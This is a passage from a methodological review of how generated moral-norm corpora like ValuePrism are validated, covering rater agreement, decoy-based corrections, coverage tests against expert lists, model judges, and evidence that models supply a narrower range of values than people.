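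Raters were told to judge whether somebody else could find an explanation reasonable, even if they disagreed with it themselves. This deliberately low bar suits a corpus meant to hold many points of view. But raters were also told to go with their instincts when unsure, and that it was okay to come across no bad examples, so a rater in a hurry could approve everything without looking careless.

The raters also barely agreed on which entries were bad. Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than by chance, was 0.04 for the entries and 0.12 for the valences. Sorensen and colleagues correctly point out that kappa tends to be low when nearly all the answers are the same. But if 3% of ratings are rejections and kappa is 0.04, a second rater would confirm a rejection only about 7% of the time. Three raters who each rejected 3% of the entries at random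 would all approve 91% of them (0.97³), which matches the published result.

ValuePrism's approval rate could mean either that the dataset has very few bad entries and most rejections were raters' mistakes, or that it has bad entries that raters don't notice.

### Planting bad entries

Researchers can find out by mixing in decoys, entries that they know to be bad, and counting how often raters approve them. Suppose raters approve a share a of the good entries and a share f of the bad ones. If θ is the true share of good entries, the share p that raters approve will be

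p = a × θ + f × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p − f) / (a − f)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is when the test for it is imperfect. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade other models' answers and adds a formula for the margin of error.

The table applies both formulas to ValuePrism's 91%. "Approve" here means that all three raters approve. The approval rates for decoys and the 97% approval rate for good entries are invented. The margins would apply if researchers had measured these rates on 100 decoys and 100 entries known to be good.

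| Share of decoys approved | Implied share of good entries | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94% | ±3 points |
| 40% | 89% | ±6 points |
| 80% | 65% | ±21 points |

If raters catch most bad entries, the true share of good entries is close to 91%. If they approve 80% of the bad entries, about a third of the corpus could be bad, and the estimate becomes very uncertain because the formula then divides by a small number (0.97 − 0.80 = 0.17).

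Sorensen and colleagues describe no decoys, so nobody knows which row applies, but their other results give some hints. If raters judge independently, a second rater would confirm about 20% of rejections under the 40% row and about 6% under the 80% row. The reported kappa corresponds to 7%. A corpus with almost no bad entries would also produce a low figure, so this doesn't show that a third of ValuePrism is bad. But it is evidence against the middle row, in which a tenth of the entries are bad and the three raters together catch most of them.

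The bottom row requires each rater to approve about 93% of bad entries, and a later study counts somewhat against this. When crowdworkers judged explanations from several models, they accepted 94.7% of GPT-4's but only 75.9% of those from the smallest version of Kaleido. They can't have accepted 93% of that Kaleido model's bad explanations, because they accepted only 76% of its explanations overall. This evidence is limited, though, because a weak model's mistakes are probably easier to spot than GPT-4's.

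For the same reason, decoys have to resemble the mistakes a strong model makes. A rater who rejects "punctuality" as a consideration in cooking dinner may still accept a fluent explanation that gets the valence wrong. The plausible but wrong arguments that Galatolo and colleagues generated for their test of models would make better decoys. Their judges, who were graduate students or more senior, reached 0.68 and 0.70 on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was much higher than for ValuePrism, probably in part because the judges had many examples of bad reasoning to agree on.

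### Reasons that nobody holds

Kaleido passed the test for false balance. For 20 hand-written situations, it gave no reasons in favor of the plainly bad actions or against the plainly good ones. But Sorensen and colleagues tested the full system, including its relevance filter, so the result isn't direct evidence about the entries that GPT-4 wrote for ValuePrism.

The situations were also easy, because the wording of many of them rules out reasons for the other side. The bad actions include "Killing someone without cause" and "Breaking a promise without a good reason", and the good ones include giving to those in need "if you can afford to". It would be harder to give no reason in favor of breaking a promise if the sentence left open why someone broke it.

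The test also used only 20 cases, so a system that invented a reason in one such case out of ten would still pass all of them about 12% of the time. The same paper's sample outputs include "High-fiving someone because their dog passed away", for which Kaleido listed compassion as supporting the high five, on the grounds that it shows empathy. The risk of invented reasons seems greater in odd or tactless situations like this one than in cases of genocide.

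### Asking what is missing

The crowdworkers who approved ValuePrism's entries could also tick a box if a value, right or duty was missing, and describe it. They did so 0.35% of the time. (The paper's introduction gives ">1%", probably a slip for "<1%".) Sorensen and colleagues take the low rate as a sign that little is missing.

Crowdworkers' silence about missing items is weak evidence that a list is complete, because approving a plausible item is much easier than thinking of an absent one. Someone who reads that honesty opposes a lie only has to recognize that this makes sense. To notice that the list omits the friend's right to decide things for herself, the same person has to come up with that idea just after reading seven others that seem to cover the subject. Sorensen and colleagues also note that checking a solution is often easier than producing one, and they found it hard to write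 complete lists themselves. Crowdworkers had even less reason to try, since each addition meant extra work. When the researchers separately asked the 613 people in their survey of personal agreement whether a perspective was missing, participants said yes 30% of the time, though many didn't say what it was.

High acceptance and few additions are therefore weak evidence of good coverage. If a list gave "honesty" as the only value at stake in every lie, raters would accept nearly all of its entries, and a rater in a hurry might add nothing.

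### Checking against a reference list

Researchers can check a generated collection for gaps by comparing it with an existing list, without having to think of what is missing themselves. Sorensen and colleagues took 41 rights from the United Nations' Universal Declaration of Human Rights. For each one, a program found the 20 closest rights in ValuePrism, and the researchers decided by hand whether any matched. They found matches for 40 of the 41, which they report as 97.5%.

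Some of the matches are loose. The Declaration says that everyone is entitled to an international order in which its rights can be realized, and the researchers matched this to "The right to freedom". They matched the family's entitlement to protection by society and the state to "The right to protection". The only right for which they found no match is protection from interference with one's privacy, but ValuePrism does contain a "Right to privacy", which the program or the researchers evidently missed. GPT-4 listed it, for example, as a reason against declaring one's complete income to the tax agency.

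The bigger limitation is that the test counts a right as covered if it appears even once in the corpus. ValuePrism has 4,600 differently named rights spread over 31,000 situations, so it would be surprising if many famous rights never came up. The test can't show whether the right to privacy, for example, appears in the situations where privacy matters, which is what a user of the corpus needs to know. It also leaves out values and duties, which make up more than three quarters of the entries.

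### Lists written without seeing the model's

In a stronger test of coverage, people write down what they consider relevant to a situation before they see the model's list. Researchers then count how many of these considerations are also on the model's list.

Coverage can depend as much on how items are matched as on the lists themselves. Suppose that for the lie to a friend, people name honesty, the friend's feelings, trust, and the risk of being found out, while the model names honesty, the friend's well-being, and courtesy. Honesty clearly matches, and feelings are close enough to well-being to count. Coverage is then 75% if trust counts as part of honesty and 50% if it doesn't.

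Zhu and Lazar (2026) ran such a test in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, using moral dilemmas from MoReBench (2025). For each dilemma, philosophers had written 10 to 30 criteria that a good moral analysis should meet. Zhu and Lazar asked models to write criteria for the same dilemmas, and a model judge decided whether each of the philosophers' criteria appeared in the model's list. The last column of the table gives the share of the philosophers' criteria that a model met when it wrote an analysis of the dilemma instead. Both columns cover 100 dilemmas and give more weight to the criteria that the philosophers considered important.

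| Model | Philosophers' points in the model's list | Criteria met by the model's analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 (2026) | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 86.2% | 53.5% |
| Mistral 7B (2023) | 85.7% | 54.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B (2024) | 83.1% | 58.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B (2024) | 81.2% | 54.4% |

This is much better evidence of coverage than a box for missing values that was left empty. Every model also covered more when asked for a list than when asked for an analysis, so coverage depends on the request. That is encouraging for ValuePrism, whose prompt asked for a list.

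But the small models did suspiciously well. Mistral 7B, from 2023, captured more of the philosophers' points than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zhu and Lazar conclude that even small models know most of the relevant considerations. The judge may instead have been lenient, or many criteria may be so general that almost any list would meet them. One of MoReBench's criteria is that the analysis lists the stakeholders affected. Researchers could check by scoring a model's list for one dilemma against a philosopher's list for another, because any matches would not be due to the model understanding the philosopher's dilemma.

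Zhu and Lazar also counted the items that the lists did not share. They chose 100 dilemmas in which the philosophers seemed to have the most points of their own, and compared the philosophers' lists with those of 11 models. An item counted as unmatched only if a numerical comparison of meanings and GPT-5.4's reading of the full lists both placed it on the same side alone. This left 2,542 unmatched items from the philosophers and 5,748 from the models, or roughly two and five per pair of lists. Each of the philosophers' items was counted once for every model whose list lacked it, so the same item can appear several times in the total.

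So even strong models missed points that philosophers thought worth including, though the selection of dilemmas makes the models look worse than they would on average. The models' larger number of unmatched items is harder to interpret, because the count doesn't separate considerations that the philosophers overlooked from padding. GPT-5.4 had the most favorable ratio of any model, with 741 unmatched items to the philosophers' 167, but it also helped judge the comparison, and model judges can favor output like their own.

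The reference lists have faults as well. By Zhu and Lazar's count, 44% of the philosophers' criteria broke MoReBench's own rule that criteria should be general, and rewriting them raised the scores of the models' analyses by 18.4 points on average. Some of this gain was inevitable, because a more general criterion is easier to meet. Even so, a model can lose points because the list's writer worded a criterion too narrowly.

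A corpus like ValuePrism is also supposed to cover the everyday norms of people who aren't philosophers, so researchers would need lists from ordinary people of different backgrounds to check its coverage. Sorensen and colleagues had the impression that GPT-4's lists were often broader than their own, but they give no numbers.

### Comparing with human judgments

Researchers can also test a corpus indirectly by training a model on it and comparing the model's answers with people's. Sorensen and colleagues collected 18 relevance judgments for each of about 700 entries. For each of five sizes of Kaleido, they correlated the model's relevance score with the share of people who found an entry relevant. The middle column shows how well each size distinguished GPT-4's entries from borrowed ones, the task it was trained on.

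| Parameters | Recognizes GPT-4's entries | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 66.0% | 0.28 |
| 220 million | 83.5% | 0.30 |
| 770 million | 87.2% | 0.31 |
| 3 billion | 88.4% | 0.30 |
| 11 billion | 89.1% | 0.25 |

A model can evidently get better at imitating GPT-4 without getting better at modeling people. The largest version of Kaleido is 23 points better than the smallest at recognizing what GPT-4 would list, but no better at predicting what people find relevant. Sorensen and colleagues suspect that the largest version does worst at predicting relevance because its scores are overconfident. The correlations with people's ratings would probably be higher on a more varied set of entries. The entries tested came from ValuePrism itself, and any two raters gave the same answer about 90% of the time, which leaves little variation to predict.

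The other comparison tested Kaleido's summed verdicts against crowdworkers' verdicts from four parts of the Commonsense Norm Bank. The figures are percentages of correct verdicts, before and after recalibration to each dataset.

| Part of the Norm Bank | Always guessing the most common label | Kaleido | Kaleido, recalibrated | Delphi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | 63.1 | 64.4 | 69.3 | 82.9 |
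| ETHICS | 51.6 | 77.9 | 78.0 | 86.2 |
| Moral Stories | 50.0 | 75.4 | 76.2 | 86.5 |
| Social Chemistry 101 | 46.7 | 48.2 | 63.0 | 78.0 |

Delphi, unlike Kaleido, had trained on labels from these collections, so it could learn how often each label occurs, how each collection words its situations, and where its workers drew the line between acceptable and good. On Social Chemistry 101, recalibration closes about half of the gap, so a large part of Kaleido's difficulty there was with the labelling scheme. On ETHICS and Moral Stories, recalibration hardly helps, but Kaleido already did far better than guessing. Those two parts have only two labels, while the others also have a neutral label, which may be hard to predict by adding up reasons for and against.

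A system can reach a wrong verdict from a good corpus, for example by counting one consideration three times in its total. Researchers could compare corpora more fairly by training two copies of the same model, one on generated entries and one on an equal number of human-written entries, and testing both on judgments that come from neither source.

A similar caution applies to Kaleido's results on the ETHICS benchmark as a whole. Kaleido averaged 43.7 across the benchmark's five subjects on the regular test and ChatGPT averaged 40.6, although only ChatGPT's prompt included examples. But human labels did help Kaleido a little, because the researchers tried up to ten wordings for each subject and kept the one that did best on 1,000 labelled examples.

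### Experts and model judges

Many recent projects still ask raters to say yes or no to a model's answer. In *The Staircase of Ethics* (2025), for example, a model assigned values to moral dilemmas, and three graduate students judged whether its assignments for 120 of the dilemmas were appropriate. They agreed with 80.3% of the assignments based on moral foundations and 83.5% of those based on Schwartz's values. Seeing the model's answer first may have made them more likely to accept it, so a better check would have people assign the values themselves and then compare their answers with the model's.

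Expert review doesn't automatically solve this problem. Parappan and Henao divided their sample of 3,000 assigned Schwartz values among ten psychologists, who approved 95% overall. No two psychologists judged the same assignment, so we can't tell whether they would have agreed. Parappan and Henao report that approval rates varied little between psychologists, but ten people could each approve 95% of the same assignments and still disagree about which 5% are wrong. The psychologists also didn't look for values that the model had failed to assign.

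Expert time is expensive, so researchers increasingly use models as judges. They then need human labels to measure how often those models are wrong. Galatolo and colleagues trained a small model on their judges' ratings to recognize good moral reasoning. It was right on 75% of the examples kept out of training, and much larger versions were no better overall. When they used it to grade other models, it accepted 98% of one model's arguments about whether an action satisfies a norm.

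These two numbers are hard to reconcile. A judge that wrongly rejected a quarter of good arguments would accept only 75% of them, even if every argument it saw was good. So either this judge makes most of its mistakes by accepting bad arguments, or it behaves differently on the new material. Either way, its 98% acceptance rate doesn't show that 98% of the new material is correct.

The correction for decoys also works when a model replaces the raters as judge. Lee and colleagues estimate the judge's two error rates from examples that people have labelled. In one of their cases, the judge correctly classifies 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones, and about 200 labelled examples are enough for a 95% confidence interval less than ten points wide. The proportion of good and bad examples in the labelled set doesn't have to match the corpus, so researchers can include as many decoys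 as they like.

For norms, it is hard to decide what the human label should be. Lee and colleagues assume that people agree or that some rule settles their disagreements. Most people may well agree if they are asked whether a norm is reasonable to hold, but if they are asked whether they hold it themselves, a majority vote would count a minority's norm as an error.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also warns that a judge's error rates may differ from one model's output to another's, so researchers who calibrate the judge on one model's norms can't assume that the same correction works for a second model. When two models score nearly the same, even a small remaining bias can rank the wrong one higher.

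Generated norms need these checks even when a model's answers are consistent. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models standard questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality. The models' answers were fairly stable under small changes in wording, but did not predict their behavior in practical tasks such as writing reference letters or recommending neighborhoods. For sexism and racism, models with worse questionnaire scores sometimes showed less bias in the tasks. Some smaller models also changed many of their answers when Jung and colleagues reversed the order of the options, so it makes sense to show both orders to a model used as a judge.

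Researchers also need to repeat the validation when they use a model for a new purpose. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) uses Kaleido to find the values in explanations that people and models gave for their moral judgments, and describes the model as "extensively validated with human annotations". Most of that validation concerned whether Kaleido's output suited a described action, which is different from whether it can identify the values that an explanation expresses. Five annotators reviewed and regrouped the values Kaleido found, which would catch incoherent categories but not values it had missed.

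### What a dataset paper should report

- The exact question that raters answered, and how the researchers drew the sample.
- The share of entries that single raters approved, the share that all of them approved, and how often a second rater confirmed a rejection.
- How often raters approved decoys, how the researchers made the decoys, and the corrected share of good entries with its margin of error.
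- Coverage of lists that people wrote before seeing the model's, with the number of unmatched items on both sides, the rule for matching, and who wrote the lists.
- For expert reviews, how many experts judged the same entries and whether they saw the model's answer first.
- For model judges, the name and version of the model, its error rates on good and bad entries that people had labelled, and the number of those labels.
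- Whether the researchers removed or corrected the entries that raters rejected.

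## Do models supply a narrower range of values than people?

Crowdworkers wrote 292,000 rules of thumb for Social Chemistry 101, and 260,000 of them (89%) are unique. GPT-4 (2023) wrote about 218,300 entries for ValuePrism, and 21,600 of them (10%) are unique. The two percentages mostly reflect how long the entries are, so the gap between them is weak evidence of homogenization, in which entries draw on fewer distinct values or viewpoints.

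| Kind of entry | Example | Total | Unique | Share unique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | Generosity | 97,700 | 4,200 | 4% |
| Right | Right to privacy | 49,000 | 4,600 | 9% |
| Duty | Duty to use resources wisely | 71,600 | 12,800 | 18% |
| Rule of thumb | It is rude to run a blender at 5am | 292,000 | 260,000 | 89% |

GPT-4 wrote the values, rights and duties in the same answers, yet its duties are four times as likely to be unique as its values. Longer entries can be worded in more ways. "It's wrong to lie to a friend", "You shouldn't lie to your friends" and "Lying to friends is bad" would count as three unique rules, although they express one norm. Forbes and colleagues asked for rules to express distinct ideas only when they were written for the same situation.

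The share of unique entries also depends on corpus size. Each additional situation about lying adds another "honesty" to ValuePrism without adding a new name, so half of ValuePrism would probably have a higher share of unique entries than the whole. Different names can also describe the same value. Kaleido, the model trained on ValuePrism, produced both "emotional well-being of Michael" and "emotional well-being of your brother" when researchers ran it on explanations of moral judgments.

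### Measuring variety

A fairer comparison sorts the entries from both sources into the same categories of values and measures how evenly they spread over them. The simplest measure is the share that belongs to the ten commonest categories. Two others use every category:

H = −Σ p × log p

N = 1 / Σ p²

Here p is the share of entries in a category, and the sums run over all the categories. The entropy, H, is the average of −log p, which is large for rare values. This is close to diversity as *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026) defines it, which is roughly the average rarity of a group's members. Dividing H by the logarithm of the number of categories gives the normalized entropy, which runs from 0 (all entries are in one category) to 1 (all categories are equally common).

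N is the effective number of values, meaning how many equally common values would give the same result. Some researchers calculate an effective number from the entropy instead, as e^H with natural logarithms, which gives more weight to rare values. Suppose two corpora each contain four values:

| | Corpus A | Corpus B |
|---|---|---|
| Shares of the four values | 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 70%, 10%, 10%, 10% |
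| Normalized entropy | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| Effective number, 1 / Σ p² | 4.0 | 1.9 |
| Effective number, e^H | 4.0 | 2.6 |

A count of unique values gives four for both. By the other measures, corpus B behaves more like a corpus with two or three.

### Ten models and a forum

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) applies such measures to the reasons that people and models gave for their moral judgments. The researchers collected posts published on the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole between July and December 2024, along with the replies, each giving a verdict and a reason. Because language models have trained on this forum and might have memorized its verdicts, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini (2024) retell each post without the forum's typical language. They then asked it three times whether the retelling came from the forum and kept only the posts for which it never said yes. About 7% of the posts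 remained, which gave the researchers 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 human judgments, an average of 32 per dilemma.

Ten models, including GPT-4o-mini, o1 (2024), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) and Llama 3 70B (2024), then judged each dilemma as many times as people had. For each dilemma, the researchers compared the share of people who found the behaviour acceptable with the share of each model's answers that called it acceptable. The two shares differed by 23 to 34 percentage points on average, depending on the model. The differences were small where nearly everyone agreed. They were largest where people were almost evenly split, because even the best models often repeated the same verdict, usually "acceptable".

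To compare the reasons, the researchers ran Kaleido on all of them and sorted the 3,783 value names it produced into 60 categories. These were the commonest:

| Value | Share of models' mentions | Share of people's mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 22.3% | 5.5% |
| Care | 12.7% | 3.9% |
| Well-being | 10.9% | 2.2% |
| Respect | 7.8% | 4.2% |
| Compassion | 6.6% | 4.5% |
| Harmony | 5.9% | 3.8% |
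| Honesty | 4.7% | 3.5% |
| Integrity | 3.9% | 3.3% |
| Justice | 3.6% | 2.2% |
| Responsibility | 3.2% | Not in the top ten |
| Freedom | Not in the top ten | 2.1% |
| Each side's own top ten together | 81.6% | 35.2% |

Nine of the ten values are the same for people and models, and autonomy comes first for both. Models seem to favor the same values as people, but they rely on those values far more heavily.

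These shares are enough to estimate the effective number of values. The squares of the ten shares add up to 0.098 for models and 0.0135 for people. The other 50 categories add the least to this sum when they are all equally common, which gives an upper limit of 10 effective values for models and 46 for people. They add the most when as many as possible are as common as the tenth value, which gives a lower limit of just under 10 for models and 37 for people. By this measure, people use about four times as many values as models do.

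The gap is much smaller within a single dilemma than across the whole collection. The mean normalized entropy per dilemma is 0.57 for people and 0.46 for models. If the researchers normalized by dividing by the logarithm of 60, the number of categories, the formula e^H gives about 10 effective values for people and 7 for models. For the whole collection, the same formula gives between 39 and 53 for people and between 12 and 18 for models. People evidently bring up different values in different dilemmas, while models use much the same ones each time. This repetition is a worse problem for a corpus than for a single answer, since a corpus has to cover many kinds of situation.

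The paper also lists the values most underrepresented in models' reasons, led by inclusivity, which is 41% more frequent in people's reasons, followed by convenience (19%) and communication (16%). These figures can't describe shares of mentions, because the values outside the models' top ten make up 18.4% of the models' mentions and at least 64.8% of people's, so on average they are at least three and a half times as common among people. The researchers may have compared raw counts, which would also depend on how many values each reason mentions.

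### How far to trust the gap

Kaleido learned from GPT-4's output, so it may overlook values that people mention but GPT-4 seldom lists. That would make people look less varied than they are. A Reddit reply is also less like Kaleido's training data than a model's tidy reasoning is, and Kaleido may turn a rambling comment into several odd labels, which would make people look more varied than they are. These results don't show which error is larger.

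People and models also responded to different texts. The commenters had read the original post, while the models read GPT-4o-mini's more abstract retelling. If the retelling leaves out that the narrator's sister has a small child, nothing in it would prompt a model to mention child welfare. A better test would show people the retellings too.

The categories are also somewhat arbitrary. The researchers started from clusters that scored 0.09 on a scale where 1 means clearly separate groups and 0 means overlapping ones, and annotators then revised them by hand. If someone merged care, compassion and well-being, as they reasonably could, the upper limits would fall to about 6 effective values for models and 34 for people. The absolute numbers therefore mean little, but the gap between models and people remains large after this merge.

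The comparison also depends on the number of speakers. The 32 comments on a dilemma come from many people, whereas collecting 32 answers from one model is more like asking one person 32 times. This may be an unfair way to evaluate a chatbot, but it is more reasonable for a corpus, because a single model often writes all the entries. The crowdsourced corpora also had fewer writers than the forum, which has thousands of users. Social Chemistry 101 had 137 workers who all followed the same guidelines, so its range of values could be narrower than the forum's.

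The difference in instructions matters most for ValuePrism. The models in this study had to give a verdict and a concise reason, so the results show which values they cite first. ValuePrism's prompt asked for a list of every relevant value, and Zhu and Lazar found that lists tend to be more complete. The gap is therefore stronger evidence about corpora in which a model writes one norm or judgment per situation than about long lists of considerations.

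### Do different models have the same habits?

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) gives reasons to doubt that models differ enough in the values they supply for a project to add variety by using several. The researchers gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests from real conversations with chatbots, and each model answered every request 50 times. They then calculated the cosine similarity between the answers' embeddings, which are lists of numbers like those NormSage uses to find duplicates.

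When each of 25 models examined in detail answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity between its answers was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Different models' answers were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same nine-word motto for a self-help page. When the 25 models wrote a metaphor about time, their answers formed two groups on a chart, one around time as a river and the other around time as a weaver.

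A similarity of 0.8 is hard to interpret without a baseline. Jiang and colleagues mention that answers to randomly chosen requests have similarities of 0.1 to 0.2. But two metaphors about time will be more similar to each other than to a recipe, whoever writes them.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, used a stricter baseline, the similarity between answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of such pairs was 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8, depending on whether a language model or a clustering program decided which ideas were different. In the original study, 61.2% of pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. So part of the apparent convergence comes from answering the same request, but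 similarities above 0.8 were still two to three times as common in the original study as among pairs expressing different ideas.

Schaeffer and colleagues also dispute the description of the answers as two groups. They collected 750 new metaphors about time from 15 models and had Claude Fable 5 (2026) label what each one compares time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers, a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%. Dozens of other comparisons, including a candle and a glacier, were rarer, and many of these came from a few models that answered with a list of options. Among the answers that gave only one metaphor, the effective number of comparisons was 1.86. Of 2,150 answers from the original study, 90.2% contained a river and 3.3% contained something related to weaving.

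With this correction, the answers still don't look very varied. One idea dominates even more than "two groups" suggests, and does so across models from different companies.

Neither study shows that people would give more varied answers. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so human writers might also mostly choose the river. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to test this by crowdsourcing human answers to three requests, but they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions and did not use them. Researchers who crowdsource norms today could face the same problem, so a corpus from 2020 may be a more reliable record of human variety than a new one.

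### Ways to widen the range

Dhingra (2026) argues in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* that whether more variety is an improvement depends on the purpose, since varied answers to a factual question are errors, while uniform answers about people's values leave some of those people out. Uniformity is therefore a flaw in a corpus that records what people care about, but not in a list of acts that a chatbot must never assist with.

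*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* tests a remedy that supplies human values in the prompt. It works in three steps:

1. From people's reasons, the researchers estimate how common each of the 60 values is for each topic. Each topic can depart somewhat from the overall pattern.
2. For each answer they want, they draw a value profile at random from the topic's distribution. A profile might contain three values with a weight for each.
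3. They ask the model to judge the dilemma according to that profile.

| | Before | With value profiles | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average difference from people's verdicts | 22 points | 8 points | – |
| Share of mentions in the top ten values | 81.6% | 51.3% | 35.2% |
| Normalized entropy per dilemma | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.57 |

The researchers report the first change as a 64.3% improvement in alignment and the last as a 13.1% increase in value diversity. That increase closes about half of the gap between models and people.

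Some of this success follows from the design, because a model given three values in its instructions will probably mention them, and the profiles came from the same collection of human reasons that served as the standard. The better match with people's verdicts is more informative, because the profiles contain no verdicts. The specific values seem to matter, since profiles drawn from the six broad moral foundations, such as care and loyalty, brought no improvement. If any random instruction helped by stopping a model from repeating one verdict, those profiles should have helped too.

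The method starts from people's reasons, so it reduces the amount of human writing needed but doesn't eliminate it. To build a corpus, researchers could have people list values for a few hundred situations on each topic, then use those lists to prompt a model for values in the remaining situations.

Combining models helped much less. Pooling the verdicts of all ten models gave an average difference from people's verdicts of 22 points, compared with 23 for the best single model. This is roughly what we would expect if models share most of their tendencies. Asking a model to answer as a Reddit user of a given age and gender gave a difference of 29 points. Adding political leaning and estimating all three traits from users' activity on Reddit gave 27. Both results were worse than those of the best models without a persona.

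Rewording a prompt is easy, but whether it helps is part of the dispute over *Artificial Hivemind*. Schaeffer and colleagues quote the paper as concluding that solutions "are needed at the model training level". Another version of the paper is milder and describes changes at the time of use as an important part of the solution, alongside training. The original evidence came from one sampling method, and Schaeffer and colleagues argue that this method has not been shown to increase variety.

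They tested five other phrasings on 12 topics with 15 models. One told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery, and another asked it to think of the metaphor most models would choose and then avoid it. All five made the embeddings more varied. The poet prompt raised a measure of how many independent directions the answers spread in, from 13.8 to 44.8.

### New values or new wording?

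Embeddings reflect style as well as content, so Schaeffer and colleagues also had a model label the idea in each answer. With the best prompts, the most common idea appeared in about 35% of the answers that the model could classify, down from 48%. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be due to chance. The share of answers that the model couldn't classify also roughly doubled, from 20% to between 39% and 45%, which makes the count of ideas less reliable.

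Unlike the metaphor studies, *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (Tan, Nam and colleagues, 2026) included human work for the same task. It compared the output of six models with 1,477 mathematics problems from a published curriculum and 3,021 comments that 61 teachers had written on students' essays. With ordinary prompts, the models' outputs were 51% more similar to one another in meaning than the human work was.

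They then tried two prompts meant to increase variety. The first asked for 20 answers with an estimated probability for each, and the second asked for 20 answers that represent diverse instructional values. On the mathematics problems, the second prompt lowered the average similarity of Gemini 3.5 Flash (2026)'s answers to 0.342, slightly below the human figure of 0.347, so by this measure they were as varied as people's.

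But the measure didn't capture what students have to do in the problems. Tan and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5 (2026) to sort the problems into types, and people who checked a sample agreed with 88% of its labels. Plain computation made up 49% of the human problems and 81% of the models'. The new prompts reduced the models' share to 64%, but problems in which students analyze somebody's reasoning or connect two representations remained as rare as before. The number of distinct words in problems that require interpretation rose by 91%, but these problems stayed below 5% of the total. Replacing names and numbers with placeholders removed between a quarter and a half of the leading models' gain in varied wording.

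Training smaller models on the human problems didn't solve this either. Of their usable problems, 96% still involved computing something or constructing something, such as a graph.

The pattern in mathematics problems resembles the one in moral judgments, although mathematics problems are not norms. Computation is the most common type among the problems people write, autonomy is the most common value among people, and models produce both even more often than people do. A generated corpus could likewise gain many new phrasings of respect for autonomy while inclusivity stays rare.

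Telling the model what kind of difference is wanted may help. In *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) replaced general requests for different answers with specific ones. For creative writing, the prompt asked for changes in tone, genre, point of view and theme. For advice and opinions, the relevant difference is between views or perspectives. On the metaphor about time, the specific prompts increased the area that the answers covered on a chart by 1.6 to 3.5 times, depending on the model. This is weak evidence by itself, because Schaeffer and colleagues found that such charts show only 25% to 41% of the variation in the embeddings.

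Jain and colleagues' tests of the measures are more useful here. Eleven people judged whether the two answers in each of 105 pairs were meaningfully different. A measure based on vocabulary correlated with their majority verdict at 0.63, and one based on embeddings at 0.78. Language models instructed on which differences matter for the task reached 0.90 to 0.94. For advice and opinions, the type of task closest to norms, these models matched the majority on every pair, but there were only 15 pairs.

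Researchers who want a more varied corpus could therefore ask models for entries that rest on different values, rather than just for different entries. They could then sort the models' entries into categories and compare the share in each category with the share among entries written by people given the same request.

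## Whose norms does each kind of corpus record?

Forbes and colleagues surveyed the people who wrote Social Chemistry 101 and found that most were white and had lived in the United States for years. Nobody can describe ValuePrism's human sources this way, because GPT-4 wrote its entries after learning from text by an unknown number of people, most of whom did not know they were contributing to a record of human values.

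### How a viewpoint gets in

A viewpoint enters a crowdsourced corpus if someone who holds it signs up for the task and sees a situation where it applies. People who never use Mechanical Turk contribute nothing, and a worker with firm views on how to treat a mother-in-law can record them only if a situation involves one. Researchers can see both kinds of gap and can fill them by recruiting other people or finding other situations, but they have seldom done so across cultures. Liu, Samir and colleagues (2025) observe in *Is It Bad to Work All the Time?* that earlier collections of norms focus mainly on Western ones.

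A viewpoint appears in a generated corpus only if the training text contains it and the model still expresses it after tuning. According to Liu and colleagues, the training text is mostly English and written by Western web users. During tuning, companies adjust the model to give answers that people rate as helpful and safe. Rios-Sialer, summarizing earlier research, reports that tuned models express less conceptual variety than they did before tuning.

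The choice of model and the wording of the prompt matter too. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) gave 21 models 43,200 short scenes in which one person helps another or refuses to. Each prompt told the model whether it already thought well or badly of the person in need, then asked it to judge the potential helper. Nearly all the models judged it good to help a good person and bad to refuse. Their judgments differed on refusing to help someone with a bad reputation. Claude 3.5 Haiku (2024) mostly condemned any refusal, while Llama 3.3 70B (2024) tended to approve of refusing such a person and disapprove of helping them. Models from the same company could differ as much as models from different companies.

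Adding a sentence to the prompt also changed the norm. When Pires and colleagues told four of the models that the goal was to maximize cooperation, all four moved towards condemning every refusal. When they asked the models to imagine themselves in the helper's place, Phi-4 became more lenient about refusals, but Llama 3.1 8B became more inclined to condemn anyone who dealt with a person of bad reputation. Switching to a newer model or editing the prompt may therefore change the recorded norm without any change in people's opinions.

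### Asking 613 Americans

To investigate whose values GPT-4 had listed in ValuePrism, Sorensen and colleagues asked a varied group of 613 Americans whether they shared them. They made a particular effort to recruit people from marginalized groups. Together, the participants made 31,000 judgments on 683 entries from 100 situations, or about 50 judgments per person. On average, they agreed with 81% of the entries.

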